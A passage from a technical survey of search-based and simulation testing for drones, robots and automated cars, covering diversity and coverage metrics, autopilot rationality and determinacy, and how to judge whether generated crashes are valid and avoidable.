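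In 2025 they measured the similarity of two tests as the area that both tests' obstacles covered, divided by the total area that either covered. This measure can be misleading for thin walls. If two tests each have one wall 2 m thick, and the second test's wall stands 2 m further along the route, the shared area is zero and the tests count as completely different, though the drone would probably fly much the same path. Small suites could also score well on diversity. On one mission, OptObstacles submitted two tests, neither of which caused a failure, and tied for the best diversity score among the entrants. It still came last overall because failures counted three times as much as diversity in the ranking.

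In 2026, diversity made up half of the ranking, split equally between obstacles and flight paths. The obstacle score is the total area covered by all obstacles in a suite divided by the average area of one obstacle, and is raised if the obstacles vary in size. Forty equal obstacles score 40 if none overlap and 1 if they are all stacked on the same spot. The flight-path score is the average dynamic time warping distance from each test's path to the most similar other path in the suite.

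Shrinah and colleagues' new tool shows how far these two scores can differ. It uses a small neural network, trained on 2,716 simulations of one straight mission, to predict how close the drone will come to two obstacles. For any other mission, the tool rotates and shifts the longest usable stretch of the route to line up with the training mission, so it can reuse the network. It then picks obstacles that maximise the competition's obstacle score while keeping the predicted distance below 1.5 m.

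On one mission, the tool scored 39.11 for obstacles and TLQD scored 9.79, but for flight paths the tool scored only 2.72 and TLQD scored 23.31. Shrinah and colleagues suggest that the tool's small obstacles barely altered the drone's course. Across the three missions, however, only 21 of TLQD's 60 scored tests brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle, compared with 58 of 60 for the tool. A suite can therefore earn a high flight-path score without finding many failures, because the measure also counts safe flights.

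By their own recalculation, the new tool would have won in 2024 and 2025 and come second in 2026. But the competition budgets don't count the 2,716 simulations used for training, which took about 270 hours at roughly six minutes each. About 10% of those randomly generated tests were critical, meaning that the drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle. The network raised the rate to 42%, or 375 critical tests in 900 further simulations. If the random generator had kept its 10% rate on the competition missions, it would have found about 350 critical tests in the same total of 3,616 simulations. With training included, the network therefore did only slightly better than random generation on these three missions, though its advantage would grow if it worked on many more.

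The network's predictions were also less accurate on missions it was not trained on. Its typical error was 0.50 m on layouts like those in its training data, but 1.35 m and 1.46 m on two of the competition missions, close to the 1.5 m threshold. On those two missions the drone crosses the obstacle area two or three times, while in the training mission it crosses only once.

### Generating the ground

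Drone tests can ignore the ground, but tests of wheeled and legged robots need varied worlds. In 2013, Arnold and Alexander proposed an early way to generate a wide range of worlds for a simulated robot. They used procedural content generation, a video-game technique that AsFault later applied to roads, and scored each run automatically by the dangerous events in it, so an engineer only has to look at the worst runs.

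Sotiropoulos and colleagues randomly generated open outdoor worlds to test a navigation system, and studied how to control their difficulty. Worlds that are too easy or that no robot could cross are useless as tests. For indoor robots, Parra and colleagues wrote a small language for describing floor plans and another for specifying how the plans may vary, for example by drawing obstacle sizes from a normal distribution.

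The best-known industrial case is the testing of Oz, a weeding robot that drives between rows of vegetables. In *The Virtual Lands of Oz* (2020), Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues generated random crop fields in the Gazebo simulator and compared the robot's failures there with those in the company's field tests. The simulated tests exposed most of the software problems found in the field tests, including the one that caused most of the failures. They also exposed one that the field tests had missed, and produced some failures that would not happen on a real farm.

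All of these generators pick worlds at random within set ranges. Khatiri and colleagues criticise such methods for being undirected. This lack of direction matters most when failures are rare, as in road tests.

Terrain search is more developed for training legged robots than for testing them. In 2020, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues taught ANYmal to walk in simulation on hills, steps and stairs, each described by a few numbers such as the height and width of a step. An algorithm kept shifting these numbers towards terrain that the robot crossed on some attempts but not on others, because a robot learns little from terrain that is trivial or impossible to cross. A tester could use almost the same algorithm to find the step height at which a finished controller starts to fall. The fitness function would need to change, though, because a tester also wants to find surprising failures, such as a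 low step that trips the robot when it arrives at an angle. ANYbotics' locomotion team has begun work on its own search-based tests.

### Robot arms and warehouse workers

A fixed robot arm has to locate objects before it can pick them up. Humeniuk and colleagues' MARTENS (2024) uses evolutionary search to look for scenes in a photorealistic simulator that make an arm's vision model fail. On two industrial tasks, it found 25% to 50% more failures than random generation. The tests run in closed loop, so the search can count the detection errors that cause a task to fail.

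A warehouse robot has to deal with people, and a person's behaviour is much harder to describe with a few numbers than a box is. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) present RVSG in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*. It generates people's behaviour using a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. They used it to test a wheeled robot made by PAL Robotics in a simulated Amazon warehouse.

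The model acts as the search algorithm, guided by a score from each simulation. It receives a labelled map of the warehouse, a grid of numbered points, the robot's route and a requirement to violate, such as keeping a safe distance. It describes a situation, gives each of two workers a task and turns each task into a path along the grid. After a further check, the paths go to a simulator, where the workers also react to the robot and to each other. The model uses the positions and the score from the run to revise the paths, up to four times. It is then given all its earlier scenarios and must write a different one.

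On five routes, Wu and colleagues compared RVSG with the same model working without scores or memory. The table gives the averages for the route that passes closest to the obstacles.

| | Without feedback | RVSG |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest object, averaged over the run | 1.95 m | 0.39 m |
| Collisions with a person | 0.7 | 8.0 |

When RVSG was set to cause collisions, it brought objects closer to the robot on all five routes. It had a much smaller effect when set to cause delay, with the robot taking 2% to 7% longer to reach its goal.

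Both the distance and the stability measures have problems. The distance score is an average over the whole run, so a worker who walks beside the robot at 0.5 m for a minute counts as more dangerous than one who steps in front of it for half a second. The minimum distance would rank them in the opposite order. For stability, the paper uses the average change in acceleration, but its formula adds positive and negative changes together, so they cancel and leave only the difference between the first and last readings. A robot that starts and ends at rest would score about zero. The reported values lie between 0.6 and 2.7, which suggests that the code correctly ignores the signs.

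Feedback and memory made the written scenarios more varied in all 15 combinations of route and requirement. The simulated movements of the robot and workers were more varied in only seven, and in none of the five that aimed at collisions. Asking the model for a new scenario did not reliably produce new movements, much as varied obstacles did not produce varied drone flights. Wu and colleagues think the guided search may explore less widely than the unguided model. They also recommend that an expert check the scenarios, because the model can include warehouse features that do not exist.

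## Measuring how much has been covered

A tester who has run 10,000 scenarios without a crash still needs to know what those scenarios left out. Coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests have reached, so a coverage figure means little until the tester names the set. Researchers who study testing for cars and robots use "coverage" for at least five different sets.

| Kind of coverage | What the tester counts | Example from the pedestrian crossing |
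|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | Values, or combinations of values, that appear in some test | 50 km/h together with a 25 m trigger distance |
| Operational design domain | Classes of situation within the domain | A crossing at dusk, in rain, on a two-lane road |
| Sensed situations | Arrangements of obstacles that matter to the car | Something 20 m ahead, slightly to the right |
| Behaviours | Different ways in which the car drove | Hard braking, or no reaction |
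| Distinct failures | Failures with different causes | Late detection at dusk |

### Parameter values and the domain

The weakest requirement on parameters is that every value appears in some test. Ten parameters with five values each need only five tests for this, because each test can use a new value of all ten. Covering every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 pairs of values and a test contains only one of them. Ten parameters need a few more, because 25 tests can cover all the pairs for at most six such parameters.

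That is far fewer than the 9,765,625 tests of the full grid, but covering every pair can still miss failures that need three conditions at once. The dusk collision depends on the light, the car's speed and the trigger distance. With five values each, these have 125 combinations, and 25 tests can cover at most 25 of them. If only one combination fails, a suite of 25 tests will usually miss it, even if the suite covers every pair.

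Coverage of the operational design domain is based on kinds of situation instead of numbers. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes a stretch of driving by features such as "the car turns left", "a pedestrian crosses" and "light rain". Each feature is defined by a logical formula that is checked against the recorded data. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the stretch. Every permitted combination of features is a scenario class, so three independent features give eight classes, and a drive that contains only one of them covers 12.5%. The features form a tree, which rules out combinations such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

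One study simulated 100 five-minute periods of city traffic in CARLA, with random maps, weather and times of day, and analysed each period once from each vehicle's viewpoint. This gave 1,104 hours of driving, divided into 113,767 stretches.

| Features counted | Share of scenario classes reached |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, light and amount of traffic | 97% |
| Other road users' movements | 72% |
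| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Each group of features looks well covered alone, but the combinations do not. When Schallau and colleagues combined the features of roads with those of other road users, three quarters of the stretches fell into only 15 classes, so more random driving would mostly have repeated those classes. Overtaking occurred in 0.25% of the stretches on multi-lane roads and never together with a red light.

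The 1,104 hours overstate the variety, because all the vehicles in a simulation share its weather and time of day, and the simulations lasted a total of only 8.3 hours. But the 26% is probably too low, because the number of possible classes is an upper bound that may include combinations that can't occur on any road.

Real drives need labels before anyone can count them this way. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict from a large American study of human drivers. People label a few video clips, a vision-language model trained on those labels adds many more, and a small model learns to predict the labels from features that the car's perception software has already computed. This reduces the work of labelling, but the small model can learn the larger one's mistakes. A list based on human driving may also lack conflicts specific to automated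 cars, such as the three cars that blocked one another in Drivora.

### What the car senses and how it behaves

Two scenarios can have different parameters and still test the car in the same way. PhysCov, which Yildiz and colleagues describe, combines sensor readings with the vehicle's dynamics to estimate the region that matters to the car at each moment. A new building far behind the car would change the scenario but not this region. The result depends on which sensors the tester uses. Lidar returns much the same picture of a pedestrian crossing the road at noon and at dusk, so if the noon crossing had been tested, a measure that used only lidar would count the dusk crossing as covered.

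Behaviour coverage records how the car responds. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) divides each run into overlapping one-second windows and summarises each window with statistics such as the mean and variance of the car's speed. A clustering algorithm sorts the windows into ten groups, so each run becomes a string of group numbers. The distance between two runs is the number of positions at which their strings differ plus the difference in their lengths, all divided by the longer length. For example, 1-1-3-3 and 1-2-3 differ at one position and by one in length, so their distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

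BehAVExplor counts a run as new behaviour if its distance from every run already in the collection exceeds 0.4. It then keeps the scenario as a starting point for further changes, even if the car was never in danger. Behaviour coverage can miss a car's failure to detect a pedestrian, because until the impact the car drives exactly as it would on an empty road, and its run looks like one already in the collection.

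### A hundred failures with one cause

Suppose a search tests the dusk crossing with a trigger distance of 25 m. It tries 50 ego speeds from 50.0 to 54.9 km/h, each once with the pedestrian walking at 5.0 km/h and once at 5.1 km/h. All 100 runs end in a collision because the car takes a full second to react. If engineers cut the delay to half a second, the car stops in time in every run. Counting distinct inputs therefore gives 100 failures, although there is only one fault to fix.

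*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that didn't affect the car's decisions.

BehAVExplor's experiments show how guidance towards danger adds to this repetition. Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo on four driving tasks, with five 12-hour runs for each method and task, and sorted the violations by hand into types. These are the averages over the four tasks:

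| Method | Violations per run | Distinct types per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 31.6 | 5.1 |
| BehAVExplor without behaviour guidance | 70.4 | 4.5 |
| BehAVExplor | 60.9 | 7.2 |

(One published total is ten higher than the sum of its parts, and the table uses the sum.) Without behaviour guidance, the search found more than twice as many violations as random testing but slightly fewer types. Adding the guidance reduced the number of violations but increased their variety. The tool's developers sorted the violations into types themselves, and they bypassed Apollo's perception software, so none of the types are perception failures.

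### How well trade-off searches cover the failures

In the crossing example, NSGA-II and similar algorithms favour scenarios in which the car hits the pedestrian hard, because these score well on both distance and speed. A low-speed collision is also a failure, but harder crashes dominate it, so it tends to drop out of the population.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, explain this geometrically. With two objectives, the best trade-offs form at most a curve, which cannot cover the area filled by failures well.

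They tested the idea on an industrial valet parking system with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. The scenario had three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. To learn where the failures were, they first ran a grid of 25 values per parameter, or 15,625 simulations. Under the loosest of three definitions of failure, 558 of them (3.6%) failed. They then gave each algorithm 2,000 simulations and repeated every search ten times.

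Coverage Inverted Distance is the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure that the search found. Suppose the failing grid points are at 45, 50, 55 and 60 km/h. A search that found failures at 58, 59 and 60 km/h has distances of 13, 8, 3 and 0, which average 6. A search that found failures only at 47 and 56 km/h has distances of 2, 3, 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The lower average means that the second search covered the failures better, even though it found fewer of them.

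The table compares random search with NSGA-II, with a version of NSGA-II that also rewards tests unlike earlier ones, and with OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates towards the best points found so far.

| Search | Failures in one example run (loosest definition) | Average distance (loosest definition) | Average distance (strictest definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 0.438 |
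| NSGA-II with reward for variety | 137 | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 0.451 |
| Random | 89 | 0.073 | 0.272 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search, but they lay close together and missed large parts of the failing region. Rewarding variety improved coverage, but not enough to beat random search. The same team also tested a classifier of handwritten digits, and random search covered its failures best under all three definitions.

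The geometric argument explains only part of this result, because it concerns the final set of trade-offs. Sorokin and colleagues counted every failure found during the search, including those the algorithm later dropped. Their result therefore mainly shows that NSGA-II keeps testing near failures it has already found.

Random search also benefits here because failures are fairly common. With 3.6% of the grid failing, 2,000 random runs find about 71 failures on average. Under the strictest definition of failure, only 0.4% of the grid failed, so the expected number falls to eight, and the difference between random search and NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant. Random search would lose its advantage if failures were much rarer, but the study could not test this because the grid was needed as a reference. Running the grid for three parameters already took 43 or 87 hours (the paper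 gives both figures), and each additional parameter would multiply that by 25.

This kind of search does better when the goal is to find the trade-offs themselves. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of disturbances that harm a system's performance a lot while changing its input only a little. The best combinations were already known, so the study could measure how quickly each method found them. In one comparison, the search scored 0.704 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.510 for random search. An engineer who wants the worst crash can therefore use NSGA-II, but its results poorly represent the situations in which the car fails.

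### Searching for variety

The reward for variety in that experiment comes from *novelty search*, which Lehman and Stanley developed as an alternative to optimising an objective. The algorithm keeps an archive of earlier scenarios and scores a new one by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive. If the archive holds crossings at 50, 51 and 52 km/h and k is 2, a crossing at 53 km/h scores 1.5 and one at 35 km/h scores 15.5. The second ranks higher, even though the car stops easily at that speed. Novelty search alone does not measure danger, so testing tools usually combine it with a fitness function.

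MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, sorts scenarios into a grid. The tester chooses a few interpretable features and divides each into bins. For the crossing, six bins of ego speed and six of sun height give a *feature map* of 36 cells. Each cell holds only the most dangerous scenario found so far with those features. The algorithm repeatedly picks a filled cell, slightly changes a copy of its scenario, simulates the new scenario and finds the cell where it belongs. The new scenario is stored there if the cell is empty or holds a safer one.

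The search therefore compares a dangerous scenario only with others of its own kind. A fatal crash at 60 km/h cannot replace a slight bump at 35 km/h, and the finished map shows at which speeds and in what light the car crashes. DeepHyperion, a tool by Zohdinasab and colleagues, applies this method to deep-learning systems. DSAGE, which generates environments for robots and other agents, reduces the computation needed by training a network to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment. The search can then fill a map with predictions and run real simulations to check the promising entries.

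The map depends on the chosen features. If the tester leaves out lighting, dusk and noon crossings compete for the same cells and the map cannot show that darkness matters. But the map quickly becomes too large as features are added, since five features with ten bins each give 100,000 cells. An empty cell is ambiguous, because it may be impossible to fill or the search may not have reached it.

Random methods can do well at this too. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten methods of generating text by how many combinations of text length and number of digits they reached. Methods that repeatedly drew new random inputs reached nearly as many as hill climbing, which improves an input in small steps.

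DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella's road-generating tool, looks for the border between passing and failing by searching for pairs of similar scenarios in which the system passes one and fails the other. It rewards pairs unlike those already in its archive. In the daylight crossing with a 25 m trigger distance, the car stops in time at 55 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 57 km/h, so these two runs form a pair. At dusk the corresponding pair is 46 and 48 km/h. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, the border is above the limit in daylight and below it at dusk, which is much more useful to an engineer than a list of crashes at 60 km/h. However, each pair locates the border at only one point, and a system with many small pockets of failure has many borders.

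### From coverage to a claim of safety

A developer whose tests cover the space and reveal no failures may want to conclude that the car is safe there. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The search space contains the hazards that the car will meet.
2. The tests lie close enough together throughout the space.
3. Between tested points, the car behaves much as it did at those points.
4. The simulator's verdict on each run is right.

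A coverage percentage cannot show whether the tester left hazards out of the space being covered. Schallau and colleagues left roadworks out of their classifier because their simulation had none, so even 100% coverage would not test how a car handles roadworks. Removing rare features also raises the percentage without any new tests. Li and colleagues note that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so tests on randomly chosen routes will seldom reach one.

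How densely the tests must fill the space depends on how many parameters a failure involves. If the car fails only when three particular parameters each fall within a certain fifth of their range, the failure region is 0.8% of the space, and 373 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it. If ten parameters must each fall within such a fifth, the region is about one ten-millionth of the space, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 29 million tests. The tester does not know in advance how many parameters a failure involves.

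The fourth premise rests on the simulator's fidelity, which is a separate matter from coverage. The third has received the most direct test.

### Eight autopilots that break the third premise

Li and colleagues identify two assumptions behind coverage arguments. One is that the autopilot is *rational*, meaning that if it passes a hard test, it also passes every easier one. They count test A as easier than test B if every response that is safe in B is also safe in A. A crossing with a 35 m trigger distance is easier than the same crossing at 25 m, because any braking that stops the car within 25 m also stops it within 35 m. A tester could run only the hardest cases on a rational autopilot and infer the results of the rest.

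The other property is *determinacy*. Suppose a car starts in state q₀, passes through q₁, q₂ and so on, and finishes safely in qₙ. If a new test starts the car in one of the intermediate states, with everything around it moving as before, a determinate car follows the same remaining states to qₙ. One passed run then covers all the states along it. A deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same test, can still lack determinacy if it drives differently when the test starts halfway.

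The tests covered four modular systems (Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into CARLA and LGSVL) and four that use one neural network for most of the driving (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). The scenarios were merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. In each, another vehicle drives at the speed limit toward the point where its route meets the ego vehicle's, and a third vehicle is stationary on the ego vehicle's route beyond that point.

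The car's acceleration and braking determine the hardest test that still has a safe way through. Suppose the car is 20 m from a merge at 5 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and can brake at 7 m/s². Another vehicle is approaching the merge at 50 km/h, and a third is stationary beyond it. The car needs 2.6 s to reach the merge, during which the approaching vehicle covers 36 m. The car arrives at 10.2 m/s and needs another 7.5 m to stop. So, ignoring the vehicles' lengths, it can merge first only if the approaching vehicle starts at least 36 m from the merge and the stationary one is at least 7.5 m beyond it. If the approaching vehicle starts more than 56 m away, the car arrives first without changing speed, and passing the test shows little about its judgement. Including many such tests in a coverage count overstates how thoroughly the car has been tested.

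The team varied the two distances from one test to the next and checked whether a car that had passed a test then crashed in an easier one. Five of the eight did:

| Autopilot | Crashes and other safety failures in tests easier than one it had passed |
|---|---|
| Apollo | 3.9% of lane changes |
| InterFuser | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes |
| MILE | 7.3% of junctions with traffic lights |
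| Transfuser | 4.2% of merges |
| LMDrive | 4.9% of merges |
| Autoware, CARLA, LGSVL | none |

Apollo also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of its merges. The three systems in the last row also drove poorly. Autoware did not change lanes from any of its four starting states, and LGSVL's autopilot failed the traffic-light tests from all four of its own.

The most common failures occurred close to the limit, where the car wrongly judged that it could go first. They made up 71.5% of Transfuser's tests at junctions with yield signs. These failures do little to weaken the coverage argument, because a tester who concentrates on the hardest cases will find them. The failures in the table are rarer but matter more, because they occur in cases the tester would have inferred were safe without running a test.

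Some changes that should make no difference also altered the result. LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 m away, but when the team added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 m away, LMDrive waited for both to pass. In the team's earlier work, autopilots that had passed a test failed it after they rotated the whole scene on the map.

Determinacy held even less often. None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL's was when braking. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop when a test started at 27.5 m/s than when it reached that speed while braking from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 m. In one test, CARLA's autopilot accelerated through a junction safely. When a new test started it partway along the same path, at the same speed and with the other vehicles in the same places, it accelerated less and crashed.

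Part of the braking result may come from describing a state only by position and speed. A car slowing from 30 m/s already has its brakes on when it reaches 27.5 m/s, while a new test may start with them off. At that speed, the car travels 26 m during a braking delay of 0.95 s. Including the brakes in the description might make the outcome somewhat more predictable from the state, but it would add another dimension for the tests to cover.

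The evidence on rationality is also limited. The published table gives one percentage per system and task, without the spread between repeated runs, so some of the smaller figures could be due to chance variation in the simulation. The systems are also open ones, which may drive less consistently than a commercial robotaxi. But the coverage argument holds only if every untested case is safe, and a developer would have to show that a particular car meets this condition.

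Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate. Braking at a constant rate, for example, is determinate. If a car has both properties, a tester could calculate how much of the scenario space a few hard tests cover. Li and colleagues find it difficult to see how anyone could guarantee rationality in a system that is one large neural network.

Random sampling supports a weaker claim, but one that does not assume the car behaves similarly between tested points. If about 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from the space all pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of scenarios fail. This treats every scenario as equally important, and those failures could still include a pedestrian at dusk.

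## Which generated failures are valid

A search may return hundreds of crashes, and an engineer must then decide which ones show a fault in the car. A crash is a valid failure if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | A pedestrian crash that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The situation is physically possible | The pedestrian appears in the lane without having walked there |
| It lies inside the operational design domain | Snow covers the road, and the developer released the car for dry roads only |
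| The other road users behave plausibly | The pedestrian changes direction three times to stay in front of the car |
| A competent driver could have avoided the crash | The pedestrian steps out 2 m in front of a car doing 50 km/h |

A program can check a scenario's physics and domain fairly easily by comparing speeds, accelerations, weather and road type with fixed ranges. Plausibility and avoidability are harder to check because they depend on how people behave and on what a driver could have known.

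Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 8 m in front of the car, in daylight on a residential street with a 50 km/h limit, and the car hits the child. The situation is physically possible, the car's operating domain includes such streets, and children do step out without looking. The crash is therefore valid if a competent driver could have avoided it.

With the usual 0.5 s delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h travels 6.9 m before the brakes respond and hits the child at about 48 km/h. A car passing the van at 27 km/h would stop in 7.8 m, before reaching the child. Whether the crash was avoidable therefore depends on the moment from which the driving is judged. Nobody could have stopped in time from 50 km/h once the child appeared, but a careful driver could have slowed down when the van came into view, because a parked van can hide a child. Slowing from 50 to 27 km/h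 at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 34 m.

A tester can also try several starting moments. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues look for all the safe trajectories a car could still take from different times in a scenario. In the child example, this method would find safe trajectories when the car is 25 m away, since hard braking would still stop it in time, and none at 8 m. But at 25 m the child is still behind the van and a driver has no reason to brake hard, so the existence of a safe trajectory does not show that a driver should have taken it.

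### Foreseeable and preventable

The international standard ISO 34502 and the Japanese industry framework behind much of it share a principle that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules set out in 2019. An automated vehicle must not cause deaths or injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, treats foreseeability and preventability as independent, which gives four groups of events:

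| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The car must avoid the accident | The car should reduce the harm |
| Unforeseeable | Developers collect such events and improve the system | Society deals with the result, for example through insurance |

JAMA tests only events that are both foreseeable and preventable, and it starts judging the car when a risk has materialised and directly affects the driving. It considers uniform tests of how well a car anticipates danger before that point inappropriate, because carmakers compete on anticipation and nobody can yet tell whether a collision will follow. Its example is a vehicle ahead whose load looks likely to fall off. Slowing down for a parked van seems to be the same kind of anticipation. If so, a car that passes every van at 50 km/h would not fail JAMA's evaluation for hitting the child.

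Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that both ISO 34502 and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping adopted JAMA's way of dividing traffic into scenario classes. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), applies only to limited-access highways, so it does not cover the child's street. JAMA extended its own framework to ordinary roads in 2023 and added pedestrian scenarios in 2026.

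To decide what is preventable, JAMA uses a model of a competent and careful human driver. Once this driver has noticed a risk, it takes 0.4 s to judge it, and the brakes act 0.75 s later. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s². At 27 km/h the model driver travels 8.6 m before it starts to brake, so it hits the child at full speed. It can stop within 8 m only from about 16 km/h or less. A car that reacts in half a second could avoid the crash at 27 km/h, but the model driver could not. A tester who relies on this model will therefore excuse an automated car for reacting as slowly as a person.

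Tran and colleagues used the model to create a set of labelled tests. They chose two manoeuvres by oncoming cars, a U-turn into the ego vehicle's side of the road and a swerve around an obstacle. For each combination of speeds and distance, they simulated the careful driver and recorded whether it crashed. With the ego vehicle travelling at 20 km/h and the turning car at 10 km/h, the careful driver crashes when the U-turn starts 15 m away but not when it starts 16 m away.

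They then ran the open-source system Autoware and six neural driving systems on scenarios just on the avoidable side of this boundary. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision. In every scenario, at least one system avoided a crash, which supports the claim that the crashes were avoidable. In one U-turn crash, Autoware had predicted that the other car would drive diagonally across the lanes and off the road, and it corrected the prediction only 0.7 s before impact. When the team added a program that brakes whenever the time to collision falls below 2 s, Autoware's U-turn crashes disappeared and only three crashes remained in 72 swerve runs.

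This method finds difficult but fair tests without search. However, someone has to model every manoeuvre by hand. The careful driver also only brakes, so the method labels a crash unavoidable if steering was the only way to avoid it.

### Other tests of avoidability

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) uses the car's sensor recordings to decide whether a collision was avoidable. A collision is avoidable only if the sensors picked up the other object for long enough beforehand, whether or not the software identified it. At 50 km/h the child is in view for less than 0.6 s, so the crash is unavoidable. In the dusk crossing, the camera records the pedestrian for some time before the software reacts, so that crash still counts as a fault.

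A simpler rule compares distances. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to write scenarios that cause collisions. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or more than v²/(2a) + 1.5 m ahead, where v is the car's speed and a = 6.5 m/s². At 50 km/h, the required space ahead is 16.3 m. The formula omits reaction delay, so it labels a crash avoidable if the car had 17 m ahead, although the car in the running example needs 20.7 m to stop. The rule also does not check whether the car could have steered into the free space in time.

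The share of collisions that were avoidable varied greatly with the driving system under test. It was 40% with the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot and 84% with a neural controller in the same set-up. A high share therefore does not by itself show that a generator produces fair tests, because a weak driving system will crash in many situations it could have handled. In a second set-up, *Teach-to-Crash* had about the same share as an earlier generator, ChatScene (80% against 79%), but found more avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios (73 against 59).

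Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a collision avoidable if the same car with different settings avoids it in the same scenario. They wanted a definition that needs no expert. They tested an industrial path planner, which lists possible paths, scores each one and takes the path with the lowest score. The score is a weighted sum of penalties for things such as harsh acceleration and danger.

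Suppose the planner can brake hard, with a penalty of 5 for harshness and 1 for danger, or carry on, with penalties of 0 and 3. With equal weights the costs are 6 and 3, so the car carries on and crashes. If the weight on danger is 3, the costs become 8 and 9, so the car brakes, which shows that the crash was avoidable.

Calò and colleagues compared two ways of searching for avoidable collisions, which the path planner could have prevented with different weights. The sequential search, based on industrial practice, first finds a collision and then looks for weights that prevent it. The combined search looks for both at once, so each candidate consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*). A genetic algorithm maximises the difference in danger between the original planner and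 the altered one, and minimises the change in the weights. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, in some cases when the sequential search found none. The sequential search tends to pick collisions so severe that no weights can prevent them.

Weights that prevent one collision may not prevent others, so in a follow-up the group searched for one set of weights that prevents several collisions. But Tran and colleagues point out that a crash may come from faulty perception or planning logic that no change of weights can repair. If the planner in the dusk crossing receives the pedestrian's position half a second late, the method may label the crash unavoidable and hide a real fault. The definition also depends on the design of one planner, so it is hard to use for comparing different cars.

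### Dynasto

Dynasto, the motorway testing tool by Humeniuk and colleagues, judges how the other car drove instead of changing the car under test. Both steps of its search, the learned adversary and the genetic algorithm, depend on rules that label every crash automatically. The team wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A crash is invalid if the adversary did any of the following before it:

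- moved into the ego vehicle's lane with less than a safe distance between them
- braked in front of the ego vehicle, in the same lane, with less than a safe distance between them
- accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane

All other crashes between the two cars are valid. If both cars can brake at the same rate a, the safe distance for a car following another in the same lane is

d = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f·τ + d_min,

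where v_f is the follower's speed, v_l the lead car's speed, τ the follower's reaction delay and d_min the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose the lead car is doing 20 m/s and the follower 30 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², a delay of 0.2 s and a minimum gap of 5 m. The follower needs 50 m more than the lead car to stop, travels 6 m during the delay and must keep the 5 m gap, so the safe distance is 61 m. If the adversary cuts in 40 m ahead and the ego vehicle hits it, the crash is invalid.

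The result depends heavily on the delay. Humeniuk and colleagues chose 0.2 s because automated cars are expected to react in about 0.1 s, a figure they took from a market-research article. With the 1.15 s that JAMA's careful driver needs, the safe distance in the example would be about 90 m. When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Dynasto's formula gives only 10 m. Under the rules, a cut-in 11 m ahead at motorway speed is therefore valid, although a human driver could not avoid a collision if the adversary then braked hard.

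The rules can also discard real faults. Each rule applies to the whole run up to the crash, so one unsafe cut-in early on invalidates a crash that the ego vehicle causes much later.

#### Reward and search

During training, the adversary chooses one of five actions at each of up to 40 steps: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Whenever it is closer to the ego vehicle than the safe distance, it receives a small reward equal to the shortfall divided by the safe distance. With a safe distance of 61 m and a gap of 40 m, the reward is 21/61, or 0.34. A valid crash adds 30 points, while an invalid crash subtracts a fifth of the shortfall, measured in metres when the unsafe manoeuvre began. With the same distances, the penalty is 4.2 points.

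The training runs all start in much the same way, with both cars at 25 m/s and the adversary 32 to 80 m ahead. The genetic algorithm covers a wider range of starts. Each of its candidates has 11 numbers: the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of each car, and the index of a recorded crash whose adversary actions it replays. The reward formula from training is also the fitness function. Training uses 3,000 of the 4,000 evaluations, and the genetic algorithm uses the other 1,000.

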